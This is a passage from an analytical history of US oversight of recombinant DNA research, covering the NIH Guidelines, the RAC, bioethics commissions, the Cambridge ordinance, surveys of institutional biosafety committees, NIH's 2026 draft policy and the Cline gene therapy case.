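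The President appointed the members of the President's Commission, so its membership changed with the administration. The first group, in 1979, included the ethicist Albert Jonsen and the lawyer Patricia King, who had both sat on the National Commission, along with a sociologist and an economist. All four had left by November 1982, when the commission published *Splicing Life*, its report on human genetic engineering. *Splicing Life* lists seven physicians, a lawyer, a rabbinical scholar and two people whose listed credentials are bachelor's degrees as members. Eight of the eleven had joined that year.

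The staff changed too, but Capron, the executive director, stayed from December 1979 to the end. Congress had authorised $5 million a year, and he used some of it to hire people with training that the commissioners increasingly lacked. The philosophers Dan Brock, Allen Buchanan and Daniel Wikler each spent about a year there. The report on genetic engineering carefully analyses the phrase "playing God", probably partly because of who was on the staff.

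### Guidelines, regulations and advice

Fredrickson admitted that when he took over NIH in 1975 he could not have explained the difference between federal guidelines and regulations. The NIH Guidelines were only conditions of a grant, so the director did not have to hold a hearing or invite comments before he issued them. Most of the verbs in the first version were "should". A scientist who ignored the Guidelines could lose NIH funding but had not broken a law.

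A regulation has legal force, and a department usually has to publish a draft and consider public comments before adopting one. Zimmerman estimated in *The Recombinant DNA Act*, a briefing for a House subcommittee, that this procedure could delay even routine administrative rules by more than a year. To protect human subjects, HEW used regulations that set out how IRBs were to review research.

In practice the penalty was often the same. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried to treat two patients abroad with recombinant DNA without authorisation, breaking both the Guidelines and the human-subjects regulations. According to Walters's foreword to Fredrickson's memoir, the director appointed a committee of NIH employees to investigate instead of asking the RAC. On the committee's recommendation, he penalised Cline's existing grants and, for three years, made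 it harder for him to get new ones.

Fredrickson preferred guidelines partly because he expected them to be easier to revise as the science advanced. But at first there was no procedure for revising them, so they stayed almost unchanged for two and a half years, while scientists grew impatient and critics attacked each proposed change as a breach of due process. The version issued in December 1978 added a procedure. NIH had to publish any proposed change at least 30 days before a RAC meeting, the committee had to discuss it in public, and the director then decided.

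In April 1981 the RAC discussed a proposal by Allan Campbell and David Baltimore, an Asilomar organiser, to turn the Guidelines into a voluntary code with no penalties. After ten months of competing drafts, the committee voted 17 to 3 to keep them mandatory for institutions that took NIH money. Some members worried that if the federal government withdrew, states and cities would impose stricter rules. In June 1982 the committee also decided not to prohibit the use of recombinant DNA for biological weapons, because the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention already prohibited this. Richard Novick's panel had asked for a statement on the subject seven years earlier.

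The Guidelines' greatest weakness was their limited reach. They covered only NIH-supported research until November 1976, when the other federal agencies that funded such work agreed to apply them too. Companies could ignore them, although most chose to comply. Fredrickson explained the problem at a March 1977 hearing, recorded in the House Subcommittee on Health and the Environment's *Bills H.R. 4759, H.R. 3191 and H.R. 4232* (1977). Government lawyers had reviewed the laws on workplace safety, toxic substances, hazardous transport and communicable disease, and concluded that no combination of them clearly covered all recombinant DNA research and that stretching them would probably lead to litigation.

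The President's Commission could not award grants or issue regulations, but Congress required agencies to respond to its recommendations. An agency that received one had 60 days to publish it in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal, and had to invite comments. It then had 180 days to accept or reject the recommendation. If it accepted, it had to act as quickly as feasible, and if it rejected the recommendation, it had to publish its reasons. Congress had put a similar duty on the Secretary of HEW for the National Commission's recommendations.

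The Ethics Advisory Board did not have this protection. The Secretary of HEW appointed its members in 1978 to advise on the department's own programmes. The board delivered a report on in vitro fertilisation research in May 1979, and the President's Commission noted in November 1982 that the department had still not acted on it.

The President's Commission could also choose some of its own subjects. Congress had given it a list that included informed consent and the definition of death, but not genetic engineering. In June 1980, more than five years after the RAC was created, leaders of Protestant, Jewish and Catholic organisations wrote to President Carter to complain that nobody in government was dealing with the fundamental ethical questions. The Commission then took up genetic engineering.

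### Why the ethics commissions kept ending

Congress set an end date of 31 December 1982 in the law for the President's Commission. The commission's authority ran until 31 March 1983, according to its chairman's letter of that day, which opens *Summing Up* (President's Commission, 1983). The bodies that followed also lasted only a short time.

| Commission | Created by | Active |
|---|---|---|
| National Commission | Congress | 1974 to 1978 |
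| Ethics Advisory Board | Secretary of HEW | 1978 to 1980 |
| President's Commission | Congress | 1980 to 1983 |
| Biomedical Ethics Advisory Committee | A board of members of Congress | September 1988 to September 1989 |
| National Bioethics Advisory Commission | President Clinton | 1995 to 2001 |
| President's Council on Bioethics | President George W. Bush | 2001 to 2009 |
| Presidential Commission for the Study of Bioethical Issues | President Obama | 2009 to 2017 |

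The 1988 committee had the most difficult start. A board of six senators and six representatives took almost two and a half years to agree on the committee's 14 members. The board wanted the committee's first reports to cover human genetic engineering, fetal research, and food and water for dying patients. The committee lasted one year.

From the 1990s on, presidents set up the commissions themselves by executive order, which was faster but tied each one to a single administration. Obama's commission held its last meeting in August 2016. In 2022 the National Academies called for a new one, noting that the country had gone through the COVID-19 pandemic without one. The National Catholic Bioethics Center has asked specifically for the return of Bush's council in *Bring Back the President's Council on Bioethics*. As of December 2026, no president appears to have appointed a new commission.

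Between 1983 and 1995, the United States had a national commission for broader moral questions for only about a year. Ethics did have permanent local bodies, the institutional review boards (IRBs), but they reviewed one study at a time. Biosafety oversight was continuous both nationally and locally. NIH opened its Office of Recombinant DNA Activities in 1976 to run the Guidelines, and each institution kept its institutional biosafety committee (IBC) because its grants depended on having one.

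### NIH as paymaster and policeman

Erwin Chargaff, a prominent biochemist, argued that NIH had an irreconcilable conflict of interest because it regulated recombinant DNA research while paying for most of it. He also thought the arrangement encroached on the freedom of scientific inquiry. These are opposite concerns, since an agency that is too partial to its scientists will regulate them too little, while one that controls their income may interfere too much.

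Walters replied to the first complaint in his foreword. He accepted that separating the two functions had theoretical advantages, but thought combining them had worked reasonably well. Most of the money for this research was federal, so scientists had a strong reason to comply. The RAC met in public and published a large record of its work. Fredrickson supported the committee but left it independent. Its staff were dedicated, and its expansion in 1978 made it broadly representative of public opinion.

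Walters was defending a system he had helped to run. His points about openness and membership answer Chargaff, because outsiders who could see the evidence could also notice favouritism. His point about money explains why scientists obeyed NIH, but it does not address Chargaff's worry, which was about what NIH would ask of them.

NIH's conflict of interest was hard to remove because funding the research gave it a reason to be lenient but was also its only means of enforcement. An independent regulator would have needed some other power, such as the right to license laboratories, and only a legislature could grant that.

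Walters doubted that the arrangement would suit the future. He noted that industry's annual spending on health research tripled to $18.6 billion between 1986 and 1995, while federal spending roughly doubled to $13.4 billion. The threat of losing a grant has little effect on a company without one. He suggested that later bodies like the RAC might report to a Cabinet secretary or an independent agency. The President's Commission had already recommended in 1982 that the next version of the RAC be independent of NIH, to avoid "any real or perceived conflict of interest".

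### Kennedy's independent commission

In 1977, members of Congress tried to create a regulator with legal powers. Fredrickson counted 12 bills on recombinant DNA in the 1977–1978 Congress, while the President's Commission counted 16. The most ambitious was S. 1217, which Senator Edward Kennedy introduced on 1 April 1977. It began as the Carter administration's bill, based on recommendations from a committee of federal agencies that Fredrickson chaired, and would have put HEW in charge. Kennedy then rewrote it.

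Kennedy's version would have set up a national commission of 11 members to write safety standards and license laboratories. Six of the 11 would have been non-biologists, though they could have been physicians or physical scientists. Fields reported that summer, in *Scientists Fight Senate DNA Bill*, that the commission would also have had a staff of federal inspectors and the power to fine. The Senate committee argued in its report that HEW was the wrong regulator because its NIH financed much of the research. Chargaff made the same argument. Kennedy's commission would have had an outside majority, like the National Commission, and powers that no ethics commission ever had.

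Scientists organised against the bill. Harlyn Halvorson, a Brandeis University biologist and recent president of the American Society for Microbiology, said it would create unnecessary bureaucracy and overemphasise the hazards, when four years of experiments had not made any bacteria more dangerous. He also objected that it would "delegate too much authority to lay people" on the local committees, where one-third of the members would have been non-biologists from outside the institution. Leaders of more than two dozen scientific groups agreed on rival principles that kept authority in HEW and gave researchers substantial representation on the local committees.

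S. 1217 got through committee but never reached the Senate floor. In early 1978 two House chairmen, Harley Staggers and Paul Rogers, tried a simpler bill that would have applied the safety sections of the NIH Guidelines to everyone for two years. It would have let the Secretary of HEW inspect laboratories, impose civil penalties of $5,000 and ask a court to stop the work. Fredrickson endorsed it as "the most promising solution yet proposed" for national standards.

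The House bill would also have created a commission to study the long-term uses of gene splicing, including all kinds of genetic manipulation. According to Zimmerman's briefing, the commission would have had "absolutely no regulatory role whatsoever". The bill would have written the existing division into law, with enforceable rules for safety and a temporary advisory body for the wider questions. The bill did not reach the floor either. In 1980 Senator Adlai Stevenson proposed only that people not covered by the Guidelines should notify the government of their work, and Congress did not act on the proposal.

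Fredrickson thought that strong appeals from scientists had made legislators less enthusiastic about the bills. Zimmerman, who had inside knowledge of the bills, gave more weight to procedure. He wrote that everyone agreed on the NIH Guidelines as the safety standard, but that the bills contained so much administrative detail that members loaded them with amendments. The two explanations are compatible, because each disputed detail gave opponents another chance to delay the bills. The experiments also continued without causing any known injury, which helped the opponents.

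### The citizens of Cambridge

The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, created an oversight body for recombinant DNA research, which Congress could not do. Harvard planned to build a laboratory there for this research, and some of its biologists objected. The city council held hearings on 23 June and 7 July 1976, as Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reported; the National Library of Medicine wrongly dates them to the summer of 1977. At the second hearing, the council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month moratorium on experiments requiring either of the two highest of the Guidelines' four levels of laboratory containment. It also voted to set up a citizens' review board.

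In an August 1976 letter (City of Cambridge, 1976), the city manager, James Sullivan, explained how he had chosen the board's members. He rejected a board of supporters and opponents because they would have spent their time trying to win over the neutral members. He also rejected a board of scientists, because scientists' own dispute had brought the issue to the city and he doubted that he could find knowledgeable ones without "preconceived views". He instead chose residents, including a nun who worked for a local hospital, a structural engineer, a businessman and former mayor, and a public health nurse.

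Cambridge Day wrote on the fiftieth anniversary that none of the members had experience in biological research. That may be true, but Sullivan's list includes John Brusch, a physician certified in infectious diseases. Cambridge's lay board therefore had the kind of expert Fredrickson later wished had been consulted on the NIH Guidelines.

The members met twice a week for about four months and worked like a jury, hearing each side in turn. They could hire consultants and ask for reports from the biohazard committees at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Meanwhile, the council extended the moratorium. The board agreed unanimously that the research should go ahead, with some safeguards beyond those NIH required.

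The council voted 9 to 0 on 7 February 1977 to turn these recommendations into law. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) made the NIH Guidelines binding on everyone in the city, whoever paid for the work. It banned the most hazardous class of experiments and required laboratories to test their new organisms for resistance to common antibiotics. Each institution's biohazard committee had to include a city-approved community representative. A permanent city committee would review proposals and visit laboratories. Violators faced a fine of $200 a day, and the health commissioner could close the facility.

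These powers were stronger than NIH's and did not depend on grants. By 1979, New York, Maryland and five towns had followed the Cambridge model. The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA* reports that Harvard disliked the local rules enough to lobby in Washington for federal standards that would override them. But companies kept coming to Cambridge, and about 130 biotechnology firms now hold permits there. Sam Lipson, who chairs the city's biosafety committee today, believes the established rules attracted the industry. He has an obvious interest in saying so, and two major universities would have attracted firms anyway, but the rules did not drive them away.

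Cambridge gave laypeople much more authority than they had in Washington, but still only over safety. Mayor Alfred Vellucci had talked of monsters and "Dr. Frankenstein's dream", but Sullivan asked the review board to consider only whether the research might harm public health. The ordinance did not restrict what scientists could use recombinant DNA for, as long as they did it safely.

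## Did the safety committees do the job they were given?

Recombinant DNA has a very good safety record, but that is weak evidence that the committees did their job, which was to prevent accidents. By 1982, when NIH had dropped most of its original restrictions, no one appears to have traced an illness to a recombinant organism. If the experiments were harmless to begin with, though, careless committees would have had the same record. People who examined the committees directly found many that did not know what their own scientists were doing, and a few that may never have met.

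### How NIH relaxed the Guidelines

By 1978 NIH had accepted that the original Guidelines were stricter than necessary. After the December 1978 revision, it amended them about every three months. Johnson lists the main steps.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| January 1980 | Lower containment for some experiments in *E. coli* K-12, the usual laboratory strain; many scientists now had to notify only their institutional biosafety committee (IBC) |
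| November 1980 | Lower containment for further host cells; simpler notification |
| July 1981 | Research with K-12 and a few other hosts exempted |
| April 1982 | Guidelines still mandatory, with prior review by NIH or an IBC for certain experiments only |

The 1981 exemption mattered most, because about 80 percent of all recombinant DNA studies used K-12. It followed a letter in which representatives of the IBCs asked to stop reviewing these experiments. The General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, later found in *Role of Institutional Biosafety Committees* (1987) that, overall, only about 16 percent of the research covered by the 1976 Guidelines still needed a committee's approval.

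The case for relaxing the rules rested mostly on K-12, a strain of E. coli that laboratories had grown for decades and that had become bad at living anywhere else. Ephraim Anderson, who had embarrassed the panel at Asilomar, was one of two British researchers who tested this in 1975 by having people swallow the bacteria. The bacteria died out within days.

In June 1977 about 50 specialists, many of them experts on gut bacteria and infection, met at Falmouth, Massachusetts. Fredrickson wished he had consulted these people earlier. Their chairman, Sherwood Gorbach, reported to him that they all thought foreign DNA could not turn K-12 into an epidemic strain. Richard Goldstein, who had attended, objected that Gorbach's report left out that they had not settled whether K-12 could pass its plasmids to the hardier strains that live in people. The following January, virologists meeting at Ascot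 in England concluded that viral DNA inside K-12 was probably less dangerous than the virus itself.

### The polyoma experiment

Two NIH scientists, Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin, tested the original fear about tumour viruses directly. They chose polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in rodents and infects mice at very low doses, so that even a slight hazard should show up. In a maximum-containment laboratory, their team put the complete viral DNA into weakened K-12 bacteria. They fed the live bacteria to some mice and injected them into others, then tested the mice for antibodies to polyoma, which would show that the virus had got out of the bacteria and infected the animal.

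The bacteria did not infect the mice. Purified plasmids carrying one copy of the viral DNA did not either, although the same DNA became infectious again once the scientists cut it free of the plasmid. But when the team used the virus lambda as the vector and inserted two copies of the polyoma DNA end to end, the injected lambda particles infected some mice, though far less efficiently than polyoma itself. This happened because a cell could recover a complete viral genome from the double copy. The team published these results in *Science* in March 1979.

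NIH took the results as reassuring. The biologists Barbara Rosenberg and Lee Simon replied in *Nature* the same year that the experiments had not covered all the risks, and that the infections from lambda deserved more attention. They were right that the experiments were limited. Rowe and Martin had tested one virus, mostly in bacteria bred to be weak, so their results could not settle Goldstein's question about hardier strains or show what might happen if a bacterium carried a gene for a hormone or a toxin. The experiments were a good test of the narrower question that had alarmed Robert Pollack in 1971, whether *E. coli* carrying a tumour virus would spread it, and the result was mostly negative.

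The order of events was less satisfactory, because NIH published its proposed plan for a wider programme of risk assessment in April 1979, more than three months after the first major revision of the rules had taken effect. This was partly because the early rules made it hard to do the experiments that would have shown whether the rules were necessary. Fredrickson writes in his preface that the Asilomar restrictions "paradoxically hobbled determination of the actual risks".

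In his foreword to the same book, LeRoy Walters estimates that Asilomar and the RAC set recombinant DNA research back by two or three years at most, and he thinks at least part of that delay was prudent given what people knew. By early 1979 even Maxine Singer, one of the first to call for caution, was complaining that the RAC was starting to resemble a "ponderous" regulatory agency. Walters does not show how he reached his figure, but it is plausible because companies were making human insulin in bacteria by the end of the 1970s, which would have been difficult if the rules had delayed the field much longer.

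### What a clean record can prove

Opponents of regulation, including Harlyn Halvorson, often pointed out that years of experiments had caused no harm. This argument has some merit, and simple statistics can show how much.

If each experiment independently has the same small chance *p* of causing harm, the chance that *N* of them all pass without harm is (1 − *p*)^*N*. The largest *p* still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that makes this chance 0.05. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, that *p* is close to 3/*N* when *N* is large. Statisticians call this 95 percent upper bound on the rate of harm the rule of three.

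For example, suppose laboratories have done 30,000 experiments with no harmful event. The upper bound on the rate of harmful events is then 3/30,000, or one in 10,000. At that rate, 50,000 experiments a year would lead to about five harmful events a year. The clean record therefore rules out little more than a technique that often hurts people.

A clean safety record is nearly useless as evidence that a rare catastrophe won't happen. Suppose that one experiment in ten million starts an epidemic that kills a million people. Running 30,000 experiments would then be unsafe, because it would kill 3,000 people on average, but there would be a 99.7 percent chance of finishing them all without an epidemic. Laboratories would need 30 million clean experiments to bring the upper bound on the risk down to one in ten million, and at the assumed rate they would probably cause an epidemic before then.

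The calculation also assumes that the experiments were alike and that someone would have noticed the harm, and neither was quite true. The early experiments took place under strict containment, so their record could not show that looser containment was safe. Harm could also be missed, because an unusual infection in a laboratory worker might be mistaken for an ordinary stomach upset. In 1987, only 30 percent of the committees at universities and other public-sector institutions told GAO that there was a programme to monitor the health of laboratory staff, compared with 66 percent among companies.

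So the experiments on K-12 were better grounds for relaxing the rules than the number of years without an incident. If a bacterium cannot survive in the gut, there is reason to expect that even a million more experiments with it will not cause an epidemic. The K-12 results would not justify relaxing the rules for a pathogen that survives well in people.

### Four breaches, 1977 to 1980

Scientists broke the Guidelines at least four times in the first years. In early 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, racing to clone the rat insulin gene, used a plasmid that NIH had not yet certified. They destroyed the clones and repeated the work with an approved plasmid. The public learned of it in September, when *Science* reported it. Late that year, NIH told Charles Thomas of Harvard Medical School to stop his recombinant DNA work because the required paperwork was not in place.

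The two cases in 1980 were more serious. Ian Kennedy, a virologist at the University of California, San Diego, had permission to clone one virus, but it turned out that his laboratory had cloned a related one that the rules did not allow. He later resigned. Martin Cline's unauthorised treatment of two patients came to light the same year.

None of the three laboratory cases is known to have made anyone ill, and the San Francisco plasmid was soon in use around the world. The cases matter mainly because they show that the system depended on scientists telling their committees the truth about experiments that no one else could see. In San Francisco, competition was enough to make good scientists break a rule, and they broke it more easily because they thought it was pointless.

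### What the committees knew

The first outside studies of IBCs found that their work was very uneven. Briggle's *Institutional Biosafety Committees* summarises two of them. Diana Dutton and John Hochheimer studied 20 committees in California and reported in 1982 that some met too rarely or too informally to do their job, and that many lacked resources. Philip Bereano argued in 1984 that scientists who used recombinant DNA often dominated the committees, so the committees took a narrow view of risk and resented regulation. All three thought joint review by scientists and laypeople was a promising idea that institutions had carried out badly.

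In May 1987, GAO did a much larger survey, sending questionnaires to the chairs of all 312 committees registered with NIH. It received 261 replies, 205 from the public sector and 56 from companies, and found that the committees generally complied with the Guidelines. Companies with registered committees tended to follow the rules more closely than universities did, even though most of these companies were participating voluntarily. However, only about half of the companies doing recombinant DNA work had registered a committee.

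The chairs were reporting on themselves, so their less flattering answers are probably more reliable. About 35 percent of public-sector chairs, and 26 percent of those in companies, thought it at least somewhat likely that scientists at their institution were doing recombinant DNA research that the committee should have reviewed but didn't know about. GAO could check this suspicion because an earlier study had identified 25 universities where researchers had been thinking of releasing engineered organisms outdoors. At 16 of them, the chair said the committee had not reviewed any such proposal and did not expect to in the next two years. The committees also lacked ecologists. Although 116 chairs thought it important to have one, only one committee did. Philippe Kourilsky had noticed the same gap at Asilomar 12 years earlier.

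The survey results were more favorable about the outside members, whom Halvorson had expected to be a burden. About three-quarters of the chairs said they would keep the outside members even if NIH stopped requiring them, and around 70 percent said these members suggested worthwhile improvements.

One of the chairs who expected no outdoor releases worked at Montana State University. In June 1987, weeks after GAO sent out its survey, Gary Strobel, a plant scientist there, injected 14 elm trees on campus with altered bacteria to test whether they would prevent Dutch elm disease. The Environmental Protection Agency had told him that he needed its approval first. He did not write to the biosafety committee until July, and it later emerged that he had run similar trials in four states from as early as 1983. The university had been doing recombinant DNA research for several years before it officially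 set up a committee in December 1986.

Strobel told newspapers that he had acted in "civil disobedience", then said he had spoken in anger. He destroyed the trees, the university's president reprimanded him, and the agency required him to find a cosponsor for future applications. The committee's chairman was disappointed and told GAO that if scientists could ignore the rules whenever the risk was low, each of them would decide which experiments needed review.

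The committee also concluded that the NIH Guidelines probably had not applied, because it did not believe that these bacteria contained recombinant DNA. The Guidelines covered work that used recombinant DNA techniques, whether or not the bacteria were dangerous, and Strobel had apparently altered his bacteria in some other way.

Getting scientists to report their work was still hard in 2001, when there were about 450 registered committees. Louis Kirchhoff of the University of Iowa told a conference that December that compliance tended to be worse for recombinant DNA than for radioactive materials, according to NIH's summary, *IBCs in a Changing Research Landscape*. One possible reason is that scientists knew radiation could hurt them, but many no longer believed that recombinant DNA could.

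### The Sunshine Project's letters

In 2004 Edward Hammond, who ran a small group called the Sunshine Project that campaigned against biological weapons, tested 390 committees by writing to ask for their minutes. The Guidelines required institutions to give these to any member of the public who asked. According to Undark's *The Worrying Murkiness of Institutional Biosafety Committees* (2022), many universities refused, and some did not seem to have an active committee. Hammond recalled that Utah State University, which did research on possible biological weapons agents, had no record of its committee ever meeting.

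NIH responded quickly to the controversy, and on 14 May 2004 the head of its biotechnology office sent every committee a memo. *Minutes of Institutional Biosafety Committee Meetings* (Patterson 2004) mentions "a number of queries". Hammond then evaluated 218 college and university committees from their replies and concluded that it would be dangerous to have them review research that terrorists could misuse. Committees and NIH officials replied that many universities had simply misunderstood guidelines broad enough to be read in several ways, according to a press report reposted in GMWatch's *Breaches in biosafety approvals at major research universities* (2005). In a further survey of 439 committees, Hammond's group judged that fewer than 5 percent gave the public adequate oversight, according to The UCSD Guardian's *Too much secrecy in biosafety oversight, report finds*.

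These results were mainly about openness, and a secretive committee may still review experiments well. Hammond's most informative test was more relevant to safety. In 2006 he asked for three years of minutes and picked out 100 institutions with laboratories at biosafety level 3 or above. Laboratories use level 3, the second highest of four levels, for organisms such as the SARS virus. He then searched federal databases for grants that seemed to need this level of containment, and checked whether each institution's minutes showed that its committee had reviewed the work.

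| Relevant federal grants that appeared in the minutes | Institutions |
|---|---|
| All | 2 |
| At least half, but not all | 11 |
| Some, but less than half | 28 |
| None | 27 |
| No relevant grants found | 32 |

Hammond (2007), in *Written Testimony of Edward Hammond*, told a House subcommittee that he could verify full local oversight at only 2 of the 100 institutions. Of those 100, 32 had no relevant grants to check, so a fairer count is 2 of 68, which is still only 3 percent.

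A missing entry also did not prove that a committee had failed to review the work. Only 27 percent of the institutions routinely named the organisms in their minutes, although NIH had told them to, and without a name it was hard to match an experiment to a grant. A third of the committees reviewed only recombinant DNA, and the Guidelines did not require a committee to review a project that involved growing ordinary plague bacteria. Hammond's figures therefore show that an outsider could not tell whether review was happening. Some places clearly were not doing it, but the figures cannot show how many.

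### Review without inspection

According to Undark, other researchers surveyed hundreds of IBCs in 2002, 2007 and 2010. Many of the committees that replied did not train their members, and many approved some experiments without involving the full committee, both of which broke NIH's rules. In 2010, nearly 30 institutions said they had no formal process for making sure that the relevant experiments reached the committee.

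NIH did sometimes step in. After Zach Adelman, an insect geneticist, joined Virginia Tech's committee in 2007, NIH found that the committee was not working properly and made it review all the relevant research on campus again. Adelman said scientists there had been used to "rubber-stamping". He later chaired the committee while seeking tenure, and sometimes had to tell senior colleagues that their work was not good enough. He became convinced that IBCs can be effective if they have a committed chair and strong support from the university.

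In a reminder to institutions, NIH warned that its penalties included suspending or ending their funding for recombinant DNA research, or requiring its approval of every project in advance. It also announced a round of site visits. But in 2022 Jessica Tucker, an NIH official, told Undark that the agency did not audit committees "because that isn't really our role as a funder". Erwin Chargaff had worried in the 1970s that a funder would make a poor regulator. Tucker saw no conflict, and said that NIH's mission was to fund research responsibly, which included oversight. But if NIH waits for problems to arise, it depends on committees to report them, and the committees may not know about them.

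Undark also repeated Hammond's test on a small scale by asking eight institutions in the New York area for their minutes. None had sent any after six weeks. Four eventually did, and after almost five months a fifth said its minutes were ready. The reporter sat in on three meetings, and the discussions were serious. Columbia had at first refused to let the reporter attend. At its meeting, a community member with a background in clinical research asked whether a laboratory that wanted to study both the SARS and MERS coronaviruses had done enough to keep them from mixing, which is the kind of question an IBC exists to ask.

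Barbara Johnson, a biosafety consultant and former federal employee, told Undark that weak programmes were rare in her experience, because institutions know how much trouble an accident would cause. She may be right about large institutions, but the available surveys can't confirm it because they measured only procedures and paperwork. No one seems to have compared accident rates at institutions with good and bad committees, which would be the most direct test of whether biosafety review prevents accidents.

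### Minutes in public

Since 1 June 2025, NIH has expected every institution to post the minutes of its IBC meetings on a public website once they are approved. NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) also announced that the agency would publish the names and roles of all committee members. Institutions may remove sensitive details and do not have to post minutes of earlier meetings. Hammond had spent years sending letters to get this information. Anyone can now repeat his comparison of grants and minutes if the minutes name the organisms.

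On 19 August 2026 NIH proposed replacing the Guidelines. Its draft policy, in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), would cover all biomedical laboratory research involving biohazards. These include natural bacteria, viruses, fungi and parasites that cause human disease, as well as toxins and genetically modified cells and organisms other than plants. The draft is separate from the July 2026 policy on gain-of-function research, which SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) covers.

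The laboratory infections that Pike counted came from ordinary germs. Yet for 50 years the rules that every NIH-funded institution had to follow applied to modified DNA, which was not known to have harmed anyone when NIH wrote them. Federal law covers work with some of the most dangerous pathogens. The draft would correct the mismatch between the NIH rules and the recorded infections by requiring committees to review other biohazards as well as recombinant DNA, as 60 percent of those in Hammond's sample already did.

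The draft would also let committees spend less time on safe work. At present the full committee has to approve every experiment that needs approval. Under the draft, one member or a small group could approve certain classes on its behalf, including work with well-characterised cell lines and with modified organisms that do not cause disease in healthy adults. Many committees were already doing something similar, against the rules, when they were surveyed. The change should improve safety if members spend the time they save on reviewing dangerous experiments. But it would also let one person decide that a project belongs in the easy category, and the committees' worst failures have come from experiments that they never properly looked at.

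For the public, the biggest change would be in how accidents are reported. According to NIH's comparison of the two sets of rules (2026), people can currently get incident reports by filing a Freedom of Information Act request and waiting. The draft would require institutions to post every report on a public website, even for minor accidents such as an animal bite that needs only first aid. Institutions would also have to send NIH the more serious reports, including those on suspected laboratory infections, any incident at the two highest containment levels, and experiments done without the committee's approval.

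Public reports of small accidents could provide the data that the argument over safety has lacked, letting researchers estimate how often containment fails without waiting for a disaster. But public reporting might also make scientists more reluctant to admit mistakes, and a laboratory that reports honestly could look worse than one that hides its accidents. How well the reporting works would depend largely on whether NIH checks the reports.

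Enforcement would still work through grants. Each institution would give NIH a written assurance that it will comply. NIH would have to approve the assurance, which would last four years. The policy would apply to all relevant research at any institution that receives NIH money, including projects NIH doesn't fund, but a company with no NIH funding could still ignore it. NIH asked for suggestions on how to encourage such organisations to comply voluntarily. It also wants IBCs to work more consistently with institutional review boards and animal-care committees, but would keep all three separate.

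The comment period was due to close on 19 October 2026, and The Academy's *Academy Update* (2026), a newsletter for supporters of medical-imaging research, still listed that date three days earlier. The Brookings Institution's *US biosafety policy and regulations* (2026) announced a public discussion for 5 November. As of early December, NIH does not appear to have published a final policy. The new rules would take effect six months after it does, so the old Guidelines will remain in force until well into 2027.

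## What happened when one committee handled both safety and ethics?

In 1984 the RAC, which had mainly dealt with laboratory hazards, took on reviewing human gene therapy, including its ethics. This became the main American test of a joint body. The RAC had its review questions ready years before the first gene therapy trial, and it debated proposals in public. But it never replaced the separate safety and ethics committees, and it declined to consider the most disputed use of the technology, which was deliberately making genetic changes that patients would pass on to their children. NIH ended the reviews in 2019.

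### Two events in 1980

In 1980, Martin Cline treated two patients without authorisation, breaking the rules for both recombinant DNA and human subjects. He wanted to treat beta-thalassaemia, an inherited blood disorder, by adding a working gene to a patient's own bone marrow cells. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Human Gene Therapy* (1984), a background paper for Congress, describes how two committees considered his plan between May 1979 and July 1980 without approving or refusing it. The human-subjects committee wanted the biosafety committee to approve it first, while the biosafety committee was waiting for the human-subjects committee. NIH would not let the RAC settle the matter because it considered the human-subjects questions much more important than those about recombinant DNA.

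Cline then proposed to insert the genes separately instead of joining them into one molecule. This was no longer recombinant DNA work, so he didn't need the biosafety committee. The human-subjects committee was still collecting comments from four consultants, and he knew of objections to starting. He treated one patient in Israel and one in Italy anyway. He used joined genes after all, without telling the committees, his collaborators or the patients. Neither patient benefited, though both were alive more than two years later.

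The institutional review board (IRB) rejected the plan, according to *Getting serious about the challenge of regulating germline gene therapy*. The paper quotes Cline as saying in his defence that he knew of no one else in the country with his skills in both animal and clinical research, and that in this sense "I must be unique".

The deadlock does not excuse Cline, because the committees had sorted out their order of review before he went abroad. But it was a real drawback of dividing the work. The biosafety committee's authority also depended on whether he joined the genes before inserting them. Joining them first made little difference to the patients, since separate genes tend to combine inside the cell anyway.

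NIH terminated two of Cline's grants, and until May 1984 he needed prior approval from NIH and his biosafety committee for any recombinant DNA experiment. John Fletcher, a bioethicist at NIH, thought the punishment showed how strong prior review had become. He compared the case with that of Stanfield Rogers, who had treated German sisters before such review was standard. According to *Human Gene Therapy* (National Academies Press), Rogers infected the three girls with a virus in the early 1970s, hoping it would supply an enzyme they lacked.

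The other event of 1980 was the letter from three religious leaders, dated 20 June. Claire Randall of the National Council of Churches, Rabbi Bernard Mandelbaum of the Synagogue Council of America and Bishop Thomas Kelly of the United States Catholic Conference wrote it after the Supreme Court allowed patents on living organisms. They asked who would control genetic experiments, who would benefit and who would bear the harm. They also raised a concern about both safety and morality, that a government can ban a dangerous chemical but may be unable to recall an organism that reproduces.

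### *Splicing Life*

That summer the President's Commission looked into the leaders' complaint that the government was neglecting these questions and found it justified. No agency was responsible for the whole field, and the federal committee meant to coordinate it was not providing continuing leadership. By the time the commissioners published *Splicing Life* in November 1982, agencies were paying more attention, but mostly to farming, industry and drug manufacture.

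The commissioners thought that scientists and officials had handled the laboratory risks well, and cited "a record of safe and fruitful research and development". The planned uses in humans raised questions at least as complex and important as those the RAC had dealt with, but had not received the same attention.

The commissioners found some human uses more troubling than others. They thought gene therapy on somatic cells, which do not pass genes on to children, resembled other new treatments and that existing ethical standards could deal with it. They thought changes to germline cells, such as eggs and sperm, needed especially close scrutiny because descendants would inherit the changes. They also worried about attempts to improve healthy people, since the line between treatment and enhancement is subjective.

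*Splicing Life* argues directly against leaving risk to technical experts. An expert might find that a procedure has a 5 percent chance of causing harm, but this does not establish whether the risk is acceptable or falls unfairly on some people. The commissioners therefore wanted a single body to consider safety, environmental hazards, commerce and ethics in "as unified a framework as possible". They expected legal controls to focus on tangible harms, but warned regulators not to neglect other concerns "because they do not fit neatly into existing institutional jurisdictions".

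They offered several designs.

| Option | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| A public-private body outside government, working alongside the RAC | Could draw on academic, commercial and religious organisations | None given |
| A revived federal interagency committee | Would involve the main agencies directly | Only government members, and exempt from the law on open advisory committees |
| A redesigned RAC, perhaps as a Genetic Engineering Commission of 11 to 15 outsiders | Could build up expertise in the whole field | Might have little to do at times |
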